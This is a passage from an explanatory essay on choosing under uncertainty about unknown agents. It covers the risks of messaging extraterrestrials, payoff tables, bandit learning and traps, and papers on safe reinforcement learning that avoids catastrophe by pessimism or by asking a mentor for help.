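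Evpatoria sent the Cosmic Call messages, and Lone Signal was another messaging project. By these estimates, a watcher with such an array couldn't have detected Lone Signal's message even from the nearest star to the Sun, 4.2 light years away. Haqq-Misra and colleagues conclude that watchers are much more likely to notice our radars and television stations than any message that had been sent when they wrote. The Arecibo telescope collapsed in 2020, but its signals are still travelling.

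These signals haven't gone very far, though. The distances in the table are limits set by signal strength, but nobody transmitted by radio until a little over a century ago, so a civilisation 1,000 light years away can't have received any of them yet. It could have learned that Earth has life, because oxygen began to build up in the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago and changed the light our planet reflects, but this wouldn't reveal that we have radios.

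Radar beams are also narrow and miss much of the sky. Haqq-Misra and colleagues compare them to pins in a pincushion. People who send messages usually aim at particular stars, often ones they think might have habitable planets, so a strong message could reach a civilisation that our radars have missed. It would also show that we were trying to communicate, which a watcher couldn't infer from a stray radar beam. Our leakage means a message would reveal less, but it doesn't show that sending one would make no difference.

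The figures also pose a problem for advocates of sending messages. Most past messages added little danger because they had little chance of reaching anyone. Haqq-Misra and colleagues think a serious attempt would have to continue for hundreds or thousands of years. A campaign on that scale could make us much easier to find, and we can't infer that it would be harmless just because Lone Signal was.

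### Which payoffs rest on evidence

We can put the dispute in a table. Suppose an attack counts as −100, help as 100, and sending a message as −1. Keeping silent means sending no messages but continuing to use radar and television. Hiding means switching them off, which counts as −20.

| | Nobody is there | Attackers who already know of us | Attackers who would notice our leakage | Attackers who would notice only a message | Helpers who answer only a message |
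|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Send** | −1 | −101 | −101 | −101 | 99 |
| **Keep silent** | 0 | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Hide** | −20 | −120 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

Hiding is the most cautious option in spirit, but it has the lowest security level because it comes too late against attackers who already know of us. Silence isn't safe, since it could still end in an attack, but it is the best option under both maximin and minimax regret. Its worst payoff is −100, against −101 for sending, and its largest regret is 99, against 101. Silence has both advantages over sending because transmitting itself lowers the payoff.

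If *f* is the probability of the helpers and *h* the probability of the attackers who would notice only a message, sending has a higher expected value than silence when

100 × (*f* − *h*) > 1.

The other three columns don't affect this comparison, because in each of them sending is worse by exactly 1.

We have good evidence for some of these numbers. Engineers can estimate what a transmission costs, and physicists can calculate how far away a given receiver could detect it. What we would lose by hiding is harder to estimate, but we know it would be a lot. Haqq-Misra and colleagues think the benefits of radio on Earth probably outweigh the possible harms of detection. City lights might also reveal us, even if we gave up radio.

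The payoffs of 100 and −100 are not based on any observation of aliens. Haqq-Misra mentions the lack of replies to the few messages that could have been answered by now as evidence that nobody is there. This evidence is weak because most of those messages were faint and brief.

Haqq-Misra thinks the dispute can't be settled without a detection, and nobody has made one. Under his neutral policy, people could listen for messages and send them as funding allowed until either effort succeeded. They would then stop sending at once so that the world could discuss what to do. But if sending had succeeded, the other civilisation would already know about us.

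### When inaction is safer

One reason to prefer inaction is that it is familiar. You may, for example, have left your lamp unlit for years and come to no harm. This is a good reason if the same agent was there all along and able to punish you, because you then have evidence of how it treats people who do nothing. If the agent is new, your past safety is a poor guide because the agent wasn't there to punish you.

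Humanity is used to leaking radio waves, so if familiarity is a reason to prefer any option, it is a reason to carry on using radar and television. But our experience covers very little, because a signal sent a hundred years ago could have brought a response by now only from within about 50 light years, even if the response travelled at the speed of light.

People also prefer inaction because they can change their minds later. If we don't send a message now, we can still send one next century, but we can't call one back. How much this is worth depends on what we might learn while we wait. Suppose the helpers and the attackers who would notice only a message each have a probability of 0.1, and we have a chance *λ* of finding out which is there before we decide. If we would send only after learning that the helpers are there, waiting has an expected value of 0.1 × 99 × *λ* = 9.9*λ*, compared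 with −1 for sending now. Waiting is worth 4.95 if *λ* is a half, but no more than permanent silence if we never learn anything. Haqq-Misra makes a similar objection to a moratorium meant to last until we know more. And if Vakoch is right about advanced civilisations, we may never learn anything by listening.

Reversing a decision also doesn't always reverse its results. A government can approve a drug that it delayed last year, but that won't bring back the patients who died in the meantime. Similarly, you could add iron to the lake next summer, but that wouldn't revive it if it had already died. Waiting keeps your options open only if no irreversible harm happens while you wait.

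Finally, inaction may attract less notice. This makes you safer if the agent has to find you before it can hurt you and if doing nothing makes you harder to find. Both conditions hold for a traveller who keeps quiet while bandits pass on the road. Keeping quiet doesn't help against a god who sees everything. Inaction can even make you conspicuous when everyone around you is acting, as when yours is the only house on the street without a lit lamp.

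## What experience of the agent can and cannot supply

The argument for the first claim assumes that nobody has any experience of the agent. Suppose the judge now starts visiting your village every month, so you can get some. You see what happens to your household each time but never learn why. Could you find out by trial and error which option is safest?

### Learning from your own results

*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Decision Making* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 1997) studies this situation. You face the same table every month, but you can't see any of the payoffs. The states can come up in any order, and an opponent who knows the table may be picking them. You choose without seeing the state, and afterwards you learn only your own payoff. In one of the paper's examples, a newly married man decides each evening whether to have tea or coffee ready for his wife. He doesn't know what mood she will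 be in, or which drink she likes in which mood, and has to learn from whether she says "thanks" or "that's terrible".

Their strategy is to try each option once, and then always take the option whose worst result so far is best. With *n* options, at most *n* − 1 of your payoffs will be below the highest security level in the table, however long you continue. They call this obvious and omit the proof, which goes as follows.

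1. Let *v* be the highest security level and *a*\* an option that has it. Since *a*\* never brings less than *v*, its worst result so far is never below *v*.
2. Suppose another option, *b*, brings less than *v*. From then on, its worst result so far is below *v*.
3. After the first *n* months, you always take an option with the best record. The record of *a*\* is at least *v*, so you never take *b* again.
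4. During the first *n* months, you take each option only once. So *b* can bring less than *v* only once in all.
5. This is true of every option except *a*\*, which never brings less than *v*. So there are at most *n* − 1 such months.

For example, suppose the judge has three moods and you have three options. You can't see this table:

| | Cheerful | Irritable | Tired | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
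| **Light every lamp** | 10 | −8 | 6 | −8 |
| **Light one lamp** | 4 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| **Stay dark** | −3 | 9 | 7 | −3 |

The first visits might go like this:

| Visit | Your choice | Judge's mood | Payoff | Worst so far (every lamp, one lamp, dark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every lamp | Cheerful | 10 | 10, –, – |
| 2 | One lamp | Tired | −1 | 10, −1, – |
| 3 | Dark | Irritable | 9 | 10, −1, 9 |
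| 4 | Every lamp | Irritable | −8 | −8, −1, 9 |
| 5 | Dark | Tired | 7 | −8, −1, 7 |
| 6 | Dark | Cheerful | −3 | −8, −1, −3 |

From the seventh visit on, you light one lamp and never get less than −1. Only the payoffs on the fourth and sixth visits were lower.

This strategy requires neither probabilities nor knowledge of what the judge wants. But you can't tell whether worse months are still to come. If the judge had stayed cheerful for fifty years, you would have lit every lamp all that time with the −8 still ahead. An option's worst result so far is only an upper bound on its security level. Even the highest security level may be intolerable. If the judge has a fourth mood in which it burns down every house, the strategy guarantees nothing better than that.

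### Knowing what you missed

Monderer and Tennenholtz also consider a standard closer to minimax regret. If all payoffs are positive, you can divide the best payoff available in a state by the payoff you got. The competitive ratio is the lowest upper limit on this ratio that any single option can guarantee. A month counts as a success if your ratio is no higher than that limit.

An opponent who can foresee your choices can defeat any fixed rule for meeting this standard. Suppose you face one of two tables and don't know which.

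| | First table, state 1 | First table, state 2 | Second table, state 1 | Second table, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 10 | 1 | 30 |
| **B** | 30 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

The opponent picks state 1 whenever you are about to choose A, and state 2 whenever you are about to choose B. In both tables, you get 1 from A and 2 from B and never see the other payoffs. In the first table, B guarantees a ratio of 5 and A gives a ratio of 30, so you succeed only when you choose B. In the second, A guarantees a ratio of 10 and B gives 15, so you succeed only when you choose A. A fixed rule makes the same choices in both tables, so in at least one of them it fails in at least half the months.

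You can escape by leaving some choices to chance, provided you learn the state after each choice. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's method, you usually take the option that looks best and occasionally pick one at random. In the long run, almost every month is a success with high probability. Like the die at the lake, this method doesn't work against an opponent who can foresee the random choices.

If you see only your payoffs, it doesn't help even if the state is set by chance. The numbers below fit another of the paper's examples, in which each state comes up a third of the time.

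| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A, in both tables** | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| **B, in the first table** | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| **B, in the second table** | 5 | 1 | 25 |

B brings 25, 5 and 1 equally often in both tables, so you can't tell from your payoffs which table you face. In the first, A is always best, and you succeed only by choosing it. In the second, B guarantees a ratio of 10, while A has a ratio of 12.5 in state 3. If you nearly always choose A, as you must to succeed in the first table, you fail in a third of the months in the second.

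Still, A isn't a foolish choice, since it averages about 20.7 in both tables, while B averages only about 10.3. The example shows that you can't learn to meet this standard from your payoffs alone, because meeting it depends on what you would have got from options you didn't take. An option's security level, by contrast, depends only on its own results.

### The rigged casino

If you care about your average payoff, you can learn to do well even if you see only your own payoffs. Computer scientists call this problem a multi-armed bandit, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. You choose repeatedly among several machines and see only what the one you played pays out. In the adversarial version, somebody may reset the machines before every play. Peter Auer and three colleagues studied this version in their 1995 paper "Gambling in a rigged casino".

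Monderer and Tennenholtz describe the aim of this work as an average payoff that is, with high probability, close to

max over *q* of [ min over *s* of ( sum over *a* of *q*(*a*) × *u*(*a*, *s*) ) ],

where *s* is a state and *q*(*a*) is the probability with which a mixed strategy chooses option *a*. This is the highest expected payoff that you could guarantee if you knew the table. At the lake it was two fish, compared with one for the best unmixed option. So you could start without knowing what either shore would yield and still average about two fish a day in the long run.

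Researchers often state such guarantees in terms of total regret, which compares your payoffs over *T* rounds with those of the best single option in hindsight:

*R*(*T*) = max over *a* of [ sum over *t* of *u*(*a*, *s*ₜ) ] − sum over *t* of *u*(*a*ₜ, *s*ₜ).

Here *s*ₜ is the state in round *t* and *a*ₜ is your choice. If *R*(*T*)/*T* shrinks towards zero, your average approaches that of the best single option. That option does at least as well as any mixed strategy would have against the same states, so you also get at least the guaranteed average in the long run.

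*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reports that total regret typically grows no faster than about √*T* if you learn the correct answer after every round. At that rate, 100 times as many rounds produce at most about 10 times the total regret, so the regret per round falls to about a tenth or less. In a bandit problem you learn less each round.

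A guarantee like this doesn't limit how bad any single round can be, and it offers little protection in the first few. It also compares options only in the states that came up. Suppose you light your lamp on the first night, and the offended judge decides to punish your household every month forever, whatever you do. All your options now bring −10, so you have no further regret. By this measure you are doing as well as possible, although you might have been happy for the rest of your life if you had left the lamp unlit.

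### When one mistake is enough

A trap is an outcome from which no later choice can recover. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give an example they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions leads to high rewards for ever and the other to low rewards for ever. You can find out which is which only by choosing, and by then it is too late to use what you have learned.

Monderer and Tennenholtz's guarantee allows for one bad month when there are two options, but it doesn't limit how bad that month can be. Their strategy also makes you try every option at least once, so it is sensible only when none of them could be fatal.

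The agent may also change its rule. Monderer and Tennenholtz say that no useful analysis is possible if the options, states and payoffs can all change arbitrarily. Their proof suggests why. You could treat each new rule as a column that was already in the table. The limit of *n* − 1 would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the number of columns. But adding a column can lower an option's security level and can never raise it. If the agent might one day punish any conduct as severely as it can, every option's security level is what it was when you knew nothing.

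If the agent judges a person only once, that person can't use what they learn from the judgement in a later choice. The God of Pascal's wager judges people after they die, so someone who learned that they had chosen wrongly couldn't choose again.

### Learners that try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows how dangerous it can be to insist on learning the best conduct in every possible world. The paper is about reinforcement learners, programs that learn from rewards. Such a learner is asymptotically optimal if, in any world that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best it could still get. This is a weak requirement, because a learner in a trap meets it by doing as well as anyone could in that trap.

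Their theorem assumes that no course of action brings nearly maximal rewards forever. Under that assumption, a learner that meets a strong version of the requirement will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction. They count the second outcome as incapacitation, because an agent with ordinary powers in the real world could destroy itself.

Suppose the learner has tried some course of action seven times, with poor results, and never tries it again. There is a possible world exactly like the real one until the eighth try, after which every reward is maximal forever. The learner's experience fits both worlds equally well, so to be optimal in the second it has to try again. The same argument applies after every later try, so the learner has to try everything infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps coming up. If some course of action has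 a 1% chance of destroying the learner each time, the learner's chance of surviving 500 tries is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

One of the paper's three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing a great deal.

A learner that assigns probabilities can decide to leave such questions open. In the paper's example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The learner assigns a 50% chance to the date never coming and a 25% chance to its having already passed. If a reward counts for 10% less with each round of delay, trying the second action once has a value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking the first. But after an unsuccessful try in round 100, the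 learner is about 99% sure that the date will never come, and another try isn't worth the lost reward. The learner may be wrong to stop, but its probabilities give it a reason to, which it would lack without them.

### Pessimism and precedent

You could also respond to untested possibilities by being pessimistic about them. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a learner that starts with a probability for each of many models of the world and updates these probabilities with experience. It selects the most probable models, adding them until their total probability exceeds, say, 95%, then chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. This resembles Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, but the learner's experience determines which models are in the set.

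For any event that hasn't happened yet, there is a model that matches the real world until the event happens and gives no reward from then on. Experience can't count against this model more than against the true one, because both fit everything so far equally well. If the learner is pessimistic enough, this model stays in the set it considers, so the worst case of causing the event is zero reward forever, and the learner avoids causing it. The argument is the same as the one about the eighth try, except that the imagined future is terrible instead of wonderful.

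This also shows that experience barely weakens line 2 of the argument for the first claim, that we cannot exclude any rule by which the agent might reward and punish. Each month's results let us exclude some rules. But however many visits the judge has made, we still can't exclude a judge who has treated us this way so far and will do the opposite next month. To learn anything about next month, we have to think such judges improbable or assume that the table stays the same.

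Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the learner is never the first to cause a given event is at least

1 − (1 − *β*) / (*c* × *w*).

Here *β* is the share of belief that the learner takes into account, *w* is the probability it first gave the true model, and *c* is the probability it first gave the model with the terrible future, divided by *w*. If *w* and *c* are both 0.1 and *β* is 0.9999, the result is 99%. The learner doesn't need a definition of disaster, because it avoids anything unprecedented that is simple enough for its models to detect. But if it gave the true model a very low initial probability, *β* has to be extremely close to 1 for the guarantee to be useful.

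A learner this cautious would avoid unprecedented good events as well. It wouldn't be the first in the village to light a lamp for the judge, or the first to stop if everyone always had. So Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who can choose an action on its behalf. The learner lets the mentor choose when it thinks the mentor might do much better than its own worst case, or when every plan has a worst case of zero. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks for help. Cohen and Hutter can't say how long this takes, and they note that traps make it impossible to limit total regret in worlds this general.

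### Borrowed experience

Cohen, Catt and Hutter also propose Mentee, a learner that asks a mentor for help when it expects to learn a lot from the answer. They tested it on a grid of 100 squares, some of which held rewards and others traps that took away 30 points at every step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than each of three asymptotically optimal learners, which explored until they fell into traps. It asked for help on about 7% of its steps. When acting on its own, Mentee could still walk into a trap if it drew the wrong conclusion from what it had seen.

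How often would you have to ask? Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. They multiply these chances, since even a 99% chance of surviving each round leaves only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred. They also assume that advice carries over to similar situations. If *x* and *x*′ are two situations and *m*(*x*) is what the mentor would do in *x*, then

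|*u*(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − *u*(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′),

where *L* is a fixed number. In other words, if you use the mentor's advice for a slightly different situation, you do only slightly worse than if you had asked again.

Asking a mentor in a shrinking share of rounds isn't enough in general. In the worst case, catastrophe can become almost certain, even if the mentor would always have avoided it. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions and makes the right action in each independent of the right action in the others. You never ask about most regions, so you have to guess there, and the small risks from wrong guesses add up.

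You can do better if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. You can then take the action you think the mentor would take, and ask whenever the situation is too unlike those in which you have seen the mentor take it. As the number of rounds *T* grows, the gap between your chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's shrinks to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which you ask. But that share can shrink slowly. If situations differ in only one respect, the upper limit on the number of questions grows roughly as *T* to the power 5/6, so a million times as many rounds could require about 100,000 times as many questions.

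The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning high rewards in a world with traps. It compares the learner with a mentor who starts in the same place but follows a separate path, so a learner that falls into a trap can't count as a success if the mentor would have avoided it.

A mentor can also help you when you never see any payoffs, even your own. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) reports a 2025 result by Joshi and colleagues about learning from demonstrations. Suppose you have listed 1,000 possible rules for which choices the judge would approve of on each occasion, and one of them is correct. Each month you make a choice and then see an elder's choice, which the judge always approves of. You can keep your mistakes to at most nine, because the bound is log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97.

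One way to do this is to start each rule with a weight of 1. Each month, you add up the weights of the rules that allow each option and choose the option with the highest total. When you see what the elder does, you delete every rule that forbids it and double the weight of each remaining rule that forbids your own choice. The deleted rules weigh at least as much as the ones you double, because otherwise the elder's option would have had a higher total than yours. So the combined weight never rises above the initial 1,000. You never delete the correct rule, and its weight doubles with each mistake, so you can make at most nine mistakes, because a tenth would raise its weight to 1,024.

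The elder doesn't have to be perfect. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives a limit on regret that depends on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible rewards. But in both cases you choose before you see the demonstration, so one of your nine mistakes could be a trap, whereas in the work on avoiding catastrophe you can ask before you act.

### Without a mentor

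In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider what you can do without a mentor if you can always abstain for a known payoff of exactly 0. They assume that acting has a positive payoff in the most familiar kind of case and that the payoff changes only gradually as cases become less familiar. If the payoff is 1 in a familiar case and can fall by at most 1 for each unit of distance from it, you can safely act in a case half a unit away, where the payoff is at least 0.5. In a case 100 units away, the payoff could be −99.

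Under these assumptions, a cautious learner can explore near what it knows and shrink its average regret to zero, if the cases keep coming from the same distribution. A learner that always acts in the first round, however strange the case, can have an infinite expected loss. But if you face a hundred cases, all 100 units away from what you know, you could lose 99 by acting even once, or miss a total payoff of 100 by always abstaining. Liaw and Plaut recommend abstaining, which is certainly safe here, but you know that only because they have stipulated its payoff. Abstaining also leaves you no way to find out what you are missing.

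Mentors need a source for their knowledge. Cohen, Catt and Hutter compare their approach to raising children. Parents let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck, and they know the difference because other people have broken their necks. Nobody has come back from Pascal's judgement to describe it, and nobody we know of has sent a message to another civilisation and received an answer. A prophet may claim to know what a god wants, but you need some reason to believe the claim before you rely on it, as you did with the rumour about the judge.

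Survivors can also be wrong about why they survived. If the judge burned down half the houses in the next valley at random, the people whose houses are still standing could tell you what they did that night, but doing the same wouldn't protect your house.
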